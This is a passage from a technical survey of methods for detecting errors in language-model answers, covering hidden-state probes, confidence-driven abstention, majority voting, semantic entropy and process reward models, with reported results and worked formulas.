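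Comparing two answers to the same question controls for the question's difficulty. Kirin did this with Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for each token. Kirin tested a probe on the first 48 tokens of reasoning about logic puzzles, excluding answers that had already stated a conclusion. Across questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence. On 1,164 further questions, token confidence combined with simple question features predicted correctness about as well as the probe.

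However, the probe scored the right answer above a wrong answer to the same question 74% of the time. This was measured on only 73 pairs, but it suggests that the probe detects more than a question's difficulty. Much of what it detects may also be visible in the text, since a language model fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens did about as well. On GSM8K, the comparison between answers to the same question was too uncertain to show whether the probe worked.

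A probe may also respond to whether the model recalls something about the subject, even if its answer is wrong. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?*, separate errors that draw on real associations with the subject from errors that don't. Errors without such associations formed distinct clusters in the hidden states and were easy to detect. Errors that drew on real associations largely overlapped with correct answers, and standard detectors failed on them. These errors, such as mixing up two facts about a famous scientist, are also among the most plausible to a reader.

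A probe's score on its own test set is a poor guide to how well it will work elsewhere. Orgad and colleagues found that error probes worked across tasks needing similar skills, but they found no universal signal of truthfulness. Servedio (2025) adds that many earlier studies used artificial true and false statements, which are less realistic than the errors models make in their own text. A team that wants a probe for medical answers therefore needs labelled medical answers from the model it will use.

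### Whether models know more than they say

A model can appear to know an answer it doesn't give when a probe separates right answers from wrong ones but the model still answers wrongly. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) shows that a badly placed threshold can produce much of this apparent hidden knowledge. One earlier study, which scored candidate answers on factual questions, found 40% more knowledge in the hidden states than in the token probabilities.

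In one experiment, Qwen3-0.6B had to judge whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from a set of premises. Half of the conclusions were valid. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A probe of its hidden states, trained on other logical structures, separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964.

The researchers also calculated the margin, which is the logit for YES minus the logit for NO. This requires no probe, and the margin's AUROC was 0.887. Margins tended to be higher for valid conclusions, but they were positive for every conclusion, valid or not, so the model always chose YES. Suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 3.6 and 3.2, and two invalid ones have margins of 2.5 and 2.1. A threshold of zero accepts all four, while a threshold of 2.93, the average of the researchers' fitted thresholds, accepts only the valid ones. In the experiment,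 using a fitted threshold instead of zero raised accuracy to 81.0% on logical structures not used to fit it.

| Measure | 0.6B model | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the written answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The probe's advantage over the margin fell from 0.076 in the smallest model to 0.008 in the largest. The 8B model's written answers were worse for a different reason, because 113 of them contained neither YES nor NO. Adding four worked examples to the prompt raised the smallest model's score to 81.4%, mostly by moving the margins towards zero while largely keeping their order.

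When token probabilities are available, fitting a threshold to them is therefore a sensible step before training a probe. The threshold must be refitted for each wording of the prompt, and it can't fix every failure. When the prompt replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, the 4B model's AUROC fell to 0.03 for one ordering of the options. The model still distinguished valid from invalid conclusions, but matched them to the wrong letters.

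The probe partly detected plausibility rather than logic. It still scored 0.817 with the premises removed, because a false conclusion can sound odd by itself. The clearest evidence of actual checking came from conclusions that used the same words but swapped two roles, where the probe scored 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

The evidence for hidden knowledge was weaker still when models wrote their own conclusions. For the 4B model under strict labels, a classifier using ten visible features, such as the answer's length, format and completeness, scored 0.947, while the hidden-state probe scored 0.818. These models often failed by writing fragments, which are visible in the output. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) points out that a poor baseline makes the gain from hidden states look larger, even if the combined detector gets worse. With a fuller baseline,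 the paper's gain from hidden states was 0.0387 for a Llama model on multiple-choice questions.

A small gap remained in the tests by Villuri and colleagues. On the 82 trials that the 4B model got wrong, the probe gave the right verdict 63.4% of the time. All their models had 8 billion parameters or fewer and the tasks were artificial, so the gap could differ for other models and tasks.

Other evidence for hidden knowledge depends on already having the correct answer. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, took hidden states from a reasoning trace and inserted each into a prompt that asked for an immediate answer. They sorted the states by whether the model then answered correctly and used the two groups to build a direction for each question. Turning the prompt's last hidden state towards this direction raised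 Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy over 25 tasks from 46% to 85%, above the 69% it reached by reasoning. But sorting the states required the answer key, and a direction averaged over a whole task left accuracy at 46%, so the method can't check an answer unless the correct one is already known.

### Directions found without labels

Labels are expensive, and for some questions nobody can supply them. Burns and colleagues proposed a way around this in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2023). They used pairs of opposite statements, such as "Austin is the capital of Texas" and "Austin is not the capital of Texas". Exactly one statement in each pair is true, so a probe for truth should give them probabilities that add up to one. If p₊ and p₋ are these two probabilities, training minimises

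loss = (p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term rewards consistency, and the second prevents the probe from assigning 0.5 to every statement. The loss is 0.01 when the two statements get probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, 0.25 when both get 0.5, and 1.45 when both get 0.9.

Properties other than truth can also satisfy this formula. If the prompt mentions a character's beliefs, that character would also accept one statement in each pair and reject the other. The probe might then track the character's opinion, because it is the most noticeable difference in the text. The loss also stays the same if the probe swaps true and false, so a few labels are still useful for finding out which end of the probe's output means "true".

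*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) tries to remove the effect of a question's topic and difficulty by comparing the answer options within each question. For each multiple-choice question the model can answer correctly, it subtracts the average hidden state of the wrong options from that of the right one, then combines these differences into a single direction. The main axis along which the options' hidden states differ gives a similar direction without labels. An option's score along either direction reflects whether the model treats it as correct, so a misconception firmly encoded in the model could score as highly as a fact.

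Asking the model for a judgement can strengthen the signal. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) reads such a direction at several points. AUROC was 0.741 at the end of a proposed answer, 0.812 after the model was asked whether the answer was right, and 0.818 just before the verdict. When the choices were "Yes" and "No", adding the direction to the hidden states moved the verdict towards approval in all 14 combinations of model and dataset. Random directions had essentially no effect, which is evidence that the model's verdict depends on the signal.

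### Whether confidence drives abstention

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To show that a model uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, did this for the choice between answering and abstaining. They turned 1,000 questions from SimpleQA into four-option questions and tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek 671B, Qwen 80B and Gemma 3 27B in several phases.

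In Phase 1, the models could not abstain. The researchers recorded the probability each model assigned to its chosen option, rescaled it using a temperature fitted on 1,000 separate questions, and asked for verbal confidence in a second prompt. GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly, and its rescaled confidence had an AUROC of 0.90.

Phase 2 added a fifth option for abstaining, which GPT-4o chose 56.6% of the time. Confidence from Phase 1 predicted these choices far better than question difficulty, topic or the availability of relevant Wikipedia text. The simplest rule that the researchers fitted to GPT-4o was

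P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(2.746 − 4.871 × confidence)))

This gives a 78% chance of abstaining at a confidence of 0.3 and a 16% chance at 0.9. But GPT-4o used its confidence inefficiently, abstaining on more than half of the questions while accuracy on the rest rose only to 69.1%. The prompt may have contributed, because it warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

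Phase 3 tested cause and effect by *activation steering*, which means adding a vector to the hidden states while the model runs. This requires access to the internals, so the researchers used only Gemma. They first took hidden states from the last token of Phase 2 prompts, on questions kept separate from the test, and calculated

confidence margin = highest probability of a real option − probability of abstaining

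The researchers kept only trials that Gemma had answered correctly, so that the contrast would reflect confidence rather than accuracy. They chose 25 of the 75 trials with the highest margins and 25 of the 75 with the lowest, balancing how often each option number appeared. The high-confidence vector was the average hidden state of the high-margin group minus that of the low-margin group, and the low-confidence vector was its negative. They scaled both vectors to 3% of the typical length of the hidden state, multiplied them by strengths from 0.5 to 2, and added them at one layer at a time on 500 new questions.

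Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions. The strongest low-confidence steering raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest high-confidence steering lowered it to 7.0%, averaged over layers 30 to 40. Accuracy on the answered questions changed much less, from 59.2% under low-confidence steering to 53.7% under high-confidence steering. The extra questions Gemma skipped under low-confidence steering were therefore only slightly more likely to be ones it would have answered incorrectly.

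A *mediation analysis* then estimated how steering produced this effect by measuring how much steering changed each of two intermediate quantities and how much each quantity changed the outcome. The shift in probability from abstaining to the best real option accounted for 67.1% of the total effect. A change in policy, meaning a different chance of abstaining at the same level of confidence, accounted for 26.2%. Results were similar after controlling for question difficulty.

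These percentages are weaker evidence than they appear, because every stage of the analysis involves the probability of abstaining. Gemma always chose the most probable option, so it abstained exactly when abstaining had the highest probability. Measuring how probability moves away from abstention is therefore close to measuring the decision itself. The steering vector has the same problem. In the low-margin group, the best real option had an average probability of 0.29 and abstaining had 0.27, so Gemma nearly abstained on these trials, and the vector may encode readiness to answer as much as confidence in the answer.

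Phase 4 changed the instructions instead of the hidden states, telling the models to abstain when their confidence was below a threshold set between 0 and 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but its confidence from Phase 1 still predicted its choices about as strongly as the threshold did. It also abstained much more than instructed. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only about 46%. Gemma largely ignored the original prompt, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and chose one that it followed.

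Verbal confidence also helped predict abstention in all four models, even after accounting for the rescaled probabilities, but it was worse than those probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. In Gemma, a probe on the hidden state just before the answer could predict both kinds of confidence, but the same hidden states predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59. Gemma tended to abstain when its confidence was low, even though its confidence was a poor predictor of whether it was right.

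The experiments support a causal role for some confidence-like signal in abstention, at least in Gemma. They cover factual multiple-choice questions that the models answered with one token and no reasoning. The analysis excludes Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4% of questions. Controlling abstention also does not improve the model's answers. Kirin tested steering along probe directions, restarting from altered hidden states and giving hard questions more computation, and none of these improved the answers.

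### How one model checks its arithmetic

In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) traced a model's checking of its own answers to particular parts of the model. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 20, 14 and 40 can reach 28 with 40 × 14 / 20. The trained model wrote out successive attempts and marked each "this works" or "not 28", so the researchers knew exactly where in the text it judged each one.

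Probes at that point separated successful attempts from failed ones with over 90% accuracy in most layers. Adding the probe's direction to the hidden states could make the model accept a wrong solution or reject a right one. The researchers then looked for the parts of the model that produce the signal and found feed-forward components in the later layers that promote words such as "success" or "incorrect". Switching off those linked to success made the model less certain, but it still accepted correct solutions.

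Switching off attention heads had a larger effect. Of the model's 576 heads, 33 gave at least 10% of their attention to the target number in the prompt when the model reached a correct solution. Comparing the result with the target would require such attention. With all 33 switched off, the model almost always failed to recognise correct solutions and kept trying new combinations.

To find a smaller set, Lee and colleagues ranked the 33 heads by how strongly their weights activate the components linked to success, then switched them off one by one. Switching off three heads, all in layer 17, was enough to disable the check. Other rankings gave different small sets that also disabled it when switched off, so these three heads are a critical part of the mechanism but not all of it.

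The same three heads had a weaker effect in the original Qwen model, which suggests that training had concentrated an existing ability in them. In a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the researchers had to switch off 351 of 1,920 heads to get a similar effect. Even then, the model usually rejected a correct solution at first and then corrected itself.

Countdown is an unusually easy case because the prompt contains the target, so the model only has to compare two numbers. To check a birth date or a diagnosis, it would have to compare its answer with what it learned in training, which may be the source of the error. Lee and colleagues expect similar signals in such cases, but they did not test this.

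## Sampling several answers and measuring agreement

Anyone who can ask a model the same question several times can measure how often its answers agree, even through an interface that returns only text. A system can use this agreement to choose the most common answer, which is called *majority voting*, or to estimate how much to trust an answer it already has.

### How majority voting works

The system samples several responses at a temperature above zero, extracts the final answer from each and returns the most frequent one. Suppose it takes five samples, each independently right with probability 0.6, and every wrong sample gives the same wrong answer. The vote is right if at least three samples are right:

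10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.683

The vote is therefore right 68% of the time, compared with 60% for a single sample. It does better if the wrong samples disagree, because two right answers then beat three different wrong ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that if the wrong answers are diverse, the right answer can win even when each sample has only a 0.3 probability of being right. The guide also gives a well-known early result, in which voting over 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on grade-school maths from 56.5% to 74.4%.

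With enough samples, the majority vote settles on the answer the model gives most often. If that answer is wrong, taking more samples makes the vote more likely to return it. This also matters to developers who train models on their own majority answers.

### Correlated errors

The 68% figure is for a model with the same 60% chance of being right on every question. If a model instead has a 90% chance on half of the questions and a 30% chance on the other half, where it usually gives one particular wrong answer, a single sample is still right 60% of the time. A vote among five samples is right on 99% of the easier questions but only 16% of the harder ones, or 58% overall, which is slightly worse than a single sample. With unlimited samples, the vote would be right on only the easier half of the questions.

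Samples for any one question are still independent draws. Across the whole set, however, their errors are correlated, because a wrong first sample suggests a hard question, on which the next sample will probably be wrong too. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the effect of an average correlation ρ between N samples:

variance of the share of right samples = (p(1 − p) / N) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

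In this example ρ is 0.375, so five samples reduce the variance only as much as two independent ones would, and no number of samples can reduce it more than 2.7 independent ones would. At ρ = 1, the model is always right on 60% of the questions and always wrong on the rest, so voting does not improve accuracy.

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, tested majority voting on GPQA Diamond with two small models and 64 samples per question. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because a few questions gained as much as 70 points. The harm is also less severe than the shares of affected questions suggest, because they include even small drops. For example, a question that the model gets right 5% of the time can lose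 only 5 points.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* tests each of two Qwen3 models with its reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong samples for the same problem were more likely to give the same answer with reasoning on. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, the probability rose from 0.38 to 0.51. But reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right, from 37% to 14% on average, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Weighting votes by confidence did not significantly improve on an unweighted vote in any of the study's 280 tests.

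### Semantic entropy

Voting works easily when answers are numbers or option letters. For answers in sentences, a system first has to decide which ones mean the same thing. *Semantic entropy* does this and then measures how widely the meanings are spread. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested it in a study published in *Nature*. The calculation has four steps:

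1. Sample several answers and record their probabilities.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question. Another language model judges this.
3. Add up the probabilities in each group and rescale the totals so that they sum to one.
4. Calculate the entropy over the groups.

semantic entropy = −Σ P(group) × ln P(group)

If the interface doesn't return probabilities, each group's share of the samples can replace its total probability. Suppose ten answers fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1. The entropy is then −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.80 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

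If the ten answers are ten different wordings of "Paris", they form one group, so semantic entropy is zero. If each wording counted as a separate answer, the entropy would be ln 10, or 2.30 nats, even though they all mean the same thing. Token entropy has the same problem because it also counts differences in wording.

Farquhar and colleagues looked for *confabulations*, which they define as wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They tested six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions, with ten samples per question. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 for detecting wrong answers across the 30 combinations of model and question set, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping answers by meaning, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a probe on hidden states.

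Semantic entropy was also tested on 150 factual claims from biographies that GPT-4 had written about 21 people. A model turned each claim into questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. Semantic entropy over these answers and the original claim detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true.

Grouping can split answers that belong together or merge answers that don't. In one of the study's examples, the method separated "1 October 1998" from "1998" and so reported uncertainty where there was none. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) adds that a question with several valid answers, such as a request to name a city in Texas, produces high semantic entropy even if the model has learned them all.

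### Tests against a single answer's probability

The baselines in the *Nature* study did not include the probability of the answer being checked, which needs no extra samples. Later studies added this baseline, and it often did better. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 methods on 17 datasets, using five samples per question. The table gives average AUROC on question answering. "Support from samples" measures whether the other samples support or contradict the answer being checked.

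| Model | Perplexity | P(True) | Support from samples | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.760 | 0.716 | 0.737 | 0.625 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.712 | 0.685 | 0.698 | 0.660 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.666 | 0.769 | 0.626 | 0.590 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.672 | 0.739 | 0.629 | 0.587 |

Semantic entropy came last for all four models. One reason may be that it gives every answer to a question the same score. If ten samples fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1, the entropy is 0.80 whether the user sees an answer from the largest group or the smallest. Comparing the samples with the answer the user sees avoids this problem, and did better for every model in the table.

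The result does not hold for every benchmark or model. With Llama-3.2-1B, Ou and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.769 for semantic entropy and 0.618 for sequence probability on one benchmark, but semantic entropy was close to guessing on another. On code, semantic entropy beat perplexity for three of the four models that Li and colleagues tested.

How the answers are matched may explain some of the variation. In Li and colleagues' maths tests, where the responses were worked solutions, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.62. The Qwen3 reasoning study also calculated entropy over the final answers alone, which could be matched exactly, and AUROC averaged 0.83 to 0.88 across its eight models. The studies used different models and questions, but extracting the final answer before grouping responses is an obvious precaution.

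### Combining agreement with likelihood

Agreement and likelihood can miss different errors, so several methods combine them. *CoCoA* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) introduces a score that multiplies an answer's uncertainty by its dissimilarity to other sampled answers.

Suppose two answers each have an average negative log-probability of 0.5. The samples are 90% similar to the first answer and 40% similar to the second. Their scores are 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, so the second answer is more doubtful.

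Vashurin and colleagues scored methods by how well they chose which answers to reject, on a scale where random rejection scores 0 and the best possible order scores 1. On question answering with Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy scored 0.397, perplexity 0.532 and CoCoA with perplexity 0.571. CoCoA also led with the Mistral and Falcon models, but its advantage over perplexity was only 0.02 to 0.04 across the three. In the comparison by Hobelsberger and colleagues, CoCoA ranked grade-school maths answers worse than sequence probability alone did. Because CoCoA multiplies by the dissimilarity between samples, its uncertainty estimate is also zero whenever every sample agrees, even if the token probabilities might have indicated an error.

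Likelihood can also improve the vote. In *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning*, Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025) discard reasoning traces with unusually low probability, then add up the probabilities of the distinct traces that reach each answer. Suppose three traces reach 12, with probabilities of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, and two reach 15, with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.03. A plain vote would select 12, but 15 has the higher total probability, at 0.08 compared with 0.04 for 12.

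On four maths benchmarks with InternLM2-Math-Plus 7B, this method needed 50% to 71% fewer samples to match the best result of plain voting. With equal numbers of samples, it raised average accuracy from 24.8% to 26.1%. For DeepSeekMath-RL 7B, the gain was at most 0.6 points on any benchmark. The method estimates the model's most probable answer with fewer samples, but it can't reliably correct the model when that answer is wrong.

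### Choosing the settings

**Number of samples.** Small samples can hide disagreement. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time, five samples will all give that answer 59% of the time, ten samples 35% and forty samples 1.5%. Zhou and colleagues note that the expected squared error of an answer's measured share is p(1 − p)/n, where p is the answer's true probability and n is the number of samples, so halving the typical error takes four times as many samples. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts the point of diminishing returns for accuracy at about 40 samples.

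The guide gives a temperature of 0.7 to 1.0 as typical for voting, and Farquhar and colleagues used 1 for semantic entropy. A lower temperature increases agreement without adding any knowledge. In the Dallas example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of "Austin" from 84% to 98%. A threshold such as "accept if 90% agree" therefore applies only at the temperature used to test it.

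**Matching answers.** Numbers and option letters can be matched exactly once they are in a standard format. For sentences, a system can test whether each one entails the other, ask a model whether they match, or compare their *embeddings*, which are vectors that represent meaning. Hobelsberger and colleagues warn that embeddings can miss contradictions, which entailment tests can detect. For code, Zhou and colleagues grouped programs by how they behaved on test cases.

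Generating samples takes nearly all the computation. *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (2026) found that entropy without grouping took 92% to 98% as much computation as semantic entropy, so grouping added little. For Llama-3-8B on one dataset, semantic entropy took about 26 times as much computation as P(True).

A system can stop sampling without changing the result once no other answer can catch up with the leading one. In the five-sample example, it can stop when either answer has three votes, which takes 4.1 samples on average. Looser rules save more samples. In simulations in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), stopping once the samples reached a consensus took 19.8 samples on average instead of 50, with the same error rate. Bahuguna stopped after eight samples if at least 75% agreed and otherwise took 64. For Qwen2.5-7B,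 this took 40 samples on average and changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points.

The samples must come from separate runs. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) examines systems that extract a provisional answer at several points in one reasoning trace and stop reasoning once the answer no longer changes. These answers share most of their reasoning, so an early mistake can make all of them wrong.

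### Errors that every sample repeats

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) isolated the errors that resampling misses because the model repeats them. They drew 15 samples per question at a temperature of 0.5 and counted an error as repeated if all the samples meant the same as the model's original wrong answer. The table gives AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, with each type of error tested separately against correct answers.

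| Signal | Errors that vary | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probabilities | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probe plus a second model's hidden states | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Semantic entropy did worse almost by definition, because answers that repeat the same error form only one meaning group and so look like a certain, correct answer. Every other signal also did worse, which is more informative. The probes kept more of their accuracy than the other signals did, but they need labelled answers.

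Among nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger models made far fewer errors that varied from sample to sample, but errors repeated across samples were about as common as in smaller models, or slightly more common. Repeated errors therefore make up a larger share of the errors in larger models.

Ding's study shows that a model's samples can often agree on a wrong answer when questions are hard. In a graduate course, 53 participants collected 265,000 samples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, with 50 samples per question in each run. On GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini, prompted to reason step by step, was wrong in 28% of its high-agreement cases.

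The participants wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions, and a few of the benchmark's answers may be wrong. Ding reran 48 questions, recording the model versions, and again found that GPT-4.1's answers agreed with each other more than the smaller model's did but were no more accurate. In a small check on newer models, with ten samples for each of 48 questions, high-agreement answers were wrong 36% of the time for Claude Opus 4.7 and 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These rates apply to very hard questions and would be lower on questions the models mostly get right.

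Some of the agreement on multiple-choice questions comes from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options, the content of GPT-4.1-mini's majority answer stayed the same across orders for only 35% of questions. Its accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, though the size of the drop is uncertain because there were so few questions. Shuffling the options between samples would expose this false agreement.

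A second model can catch some repeated errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. Ding found more overlap between GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 14 questions they both got wrong. The figures differ partly because Ding counted only questions that both models got wrong, and these had just three wrong options. A second model helps most when it can answer the question correctly, but two models that can't may still agree on the same wrong answer.

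## Scoring reasoning step by step

Agreement between samples shows only that several reasoning traces end in the same answer, and a trace can reach the right answer through a wrong step. Someone who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes correctly gets 1/4, but the same method wrongly turns 15/35 into 1/3. The error matters to anyone who reuses the reasoning. A proof has no short final answer to compare, so only its steps can be checked.

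Long solutions are rarely correct throughout. For *Hard2Verify*, three leading models of 2025 wrote 200 solutions to Olympiad-level maths problems, and human experts graded 1,860 steps in them. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct from start to finish.

### One score for the answer or one for each step

An *outcome reward model* reads a question and a complete response and returns one score. A process reward model returns a score for every step, given the question and the steps before it:

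outcome score = R(question, whole response)

score of step i = R(question, steps 1 to i)

The simplest process reward models are *discriminative*. Developers take a language model and replace the layer that predicts tokens with one that outputs a single number between 0 and 1. They then train it on labelled steps to minimise

loss = −Σᵢ [yᵢ ln rᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − rᵢ)]

where rᵢ is the score of step i and yᵢ is 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one. Giving a bad step a score of 0.6 adds 0.92 to the loss, and giving it 0.9 adds 2.30.

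The formula doesn't specify what makes a step good. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) distinguish between labeling a step by whether it is correct and labeling it by its value, meaning the chance that it leads to the right final answer. A true but useless remark is correct but has little value, while a mistake that the model will fix two lines later may still have high value.

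The usual test of a step scorer is *ProcessBench*, a set of 3,400 solutions to maths problems from grade-school to Olympiad level. Human experts marked the first wrong step in each solution or recorded that there was none, and the scorer has to give the same verdict. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies:

F1 = 2 × (accuracy on flawed solutions) × (accuracy on sound solutions) / (sum of the two)

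A scorer that identifies the faulty step in 60% of flawed solutions and accepts 90% of correct ones gets 0.72, usually written as 72. A scorer that accepts every solution gets 0.

### Labels from people and from continuations

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released the first large set of step labels, PRM800K, in 2023. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) reports that it took about 800,000 human labels to cover 12,000 problems. Each label takes far longer on harder problems. *Hard2Verify* took over 500 hours of human work, or about 16 minutes per step, including reviews. Annotators also need a rule for labeling the steps after an error. *Hard2Verify* counts every step that builds on a mistake as wrong, while ProcessBench needs no such rule because annotators mark only the first wrong step.

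When developers know the final answer, they can estimate a step's value automatically. They cut the solution off after the step, have a model finish it K times and count the successes:

value of a step = continuations that reach the known answer / K

If 6 of 8 continuations from a step reach the correct answer, the step's value is 0.75. A common rule labels the step right if at least one continuation succeeds and wrong otherwise.

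This rule makes mistakes in both directions. On a hard problem, the model may succeed only 10% of the time even after a sound step. With eight continuations, there is then a 43% chance that all of them fail and the step gets the wrong label. *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore used 128 continuations per step for the hardest problems and 32 for the easiest.

More continuations make the opposite mistake more likely. A model can notice an earlier error and repair it, or reach the answer by luck, so a wrong step can have a value well above zero. Zhao and colleagues saw this in many steps. Their remedy compares the value after a step with the value before it:

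relative progress = value after the step / value before the step

A step is labeled right if the success rate of continuations after it is at least 0.8 times the rate before it. Suppose 6 of 8 continuations succeeded before a step and 3 of 8 succeed after it. The ratio is 0.5, so the step is labeled wrong even though three continuations recovered. If 5 of 8 succeed, the ratio is 0.83 and the step passes. An error would still pass if nearly every continuation repaired it, and a stronger model repairs more errors. The method also takes a lot of compute, since a ten-step solution with 64 continuations per step requires generating 640 continuations.

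*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) scores a step by how far it moves the model towards the known answer, instead of by the share of successful continuations. The new score was better at ranking correct steps above wrong ones.

### Labels from a stronger model, with and without the answer

A stronger model can judge directly whether each step is correct, regardless of what happens later, but any error it misses becomes a wrong label. Zhao and colleagues combined this method with labels from continuations. They kept a solution only if QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, agreed with those labels at every step, which removed about 51% of the data.

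Alibaba's developers filtered the training data for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B in a similar way. The model scores 73.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for a scorer of the same size trained on PRM800K, which was labeled by humans. Human labels evidently don't guarantee a better scorer, though the two training sets also differ in other ways.

Some labels come from external checks. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that labels steps with formal verification tools, which works only for reasoning that can be translated into formal logic. It also describes a method that asks people for labels only where the automatic signals are uncertain.

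Both the continuation method and the filtering by Zhao and colleagues require the final answer. Rahman and colleagues did not use it. They sampled eight solutions to each of 8,000 maths problems and had Qwen3-32B check every solution 16 times. For each step they took the majority verdict, then kept one written check that agreed with the majority on all steps. They trained a scorer based on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on these checks. The table compares this scorer with others trained on different labels.

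| How the labels were made | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|
| One check | 63.9 |
| One check by a model that saw the known answer | 66.4 |
| 16 checks, majority on the final verdict | 66.6 |
| 16 checks, majority on each step | 67.5 |

Showing the checking model the known answer helped less than having it check repeatedly. Rahman and colleagues explain that the answer distracted the model from the steps, so it accepted flawed steps when the final answer was right and rejected sound steps when the final answer was wrong. On 788 steps that the researchers labelled themselves, the majority verdict on each step from repeated checks matched their labels 89% of the time, compared with 76% for a single check.

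The lead of 1.1 points over labels made with the answer is small. The more important result is that labels made without any answers did about as well, though making them took roughly a million checks. But all 16 checks of a solution came from Qwen3-32B, so an error that this model always overlooks stays in the labels. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, warn that rewards become more vulnerable to correlated errors as they depend less on independent evidence.

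### Turning likelihood into step scores

A scorer can also learn to score steps from outcome labels alone. An *implicit process reward* compares two copies of a language model. One copy, the reference model, stays fixed, and developers train the other on whole responses whose final answers they know to be right or wrong. The score of a response y is a scaled log-ratio of its probabilities under the two models:

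R(y) = β ln [p_trained(y) / p_ref(y)]

Here β is a constant that sets the scale, and both probabilities depend on the question. Training raises R for responses with right answers and lowers it for the others. One way to do this is to treat 1/(1 + exp(−R)) as the predicted probability that the answer is right and apply the loss given earlier to the whole response.

The logarithm turns the ratio of the two probabilities into a sum over tokens, and grouping the tokens by step gives

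R(y) = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

rᵢ = β × Σ ln [p_trained(token) / p_ref(token)], summed over the tokens of step i

Every step now has a score, although nobody labelled any steps.

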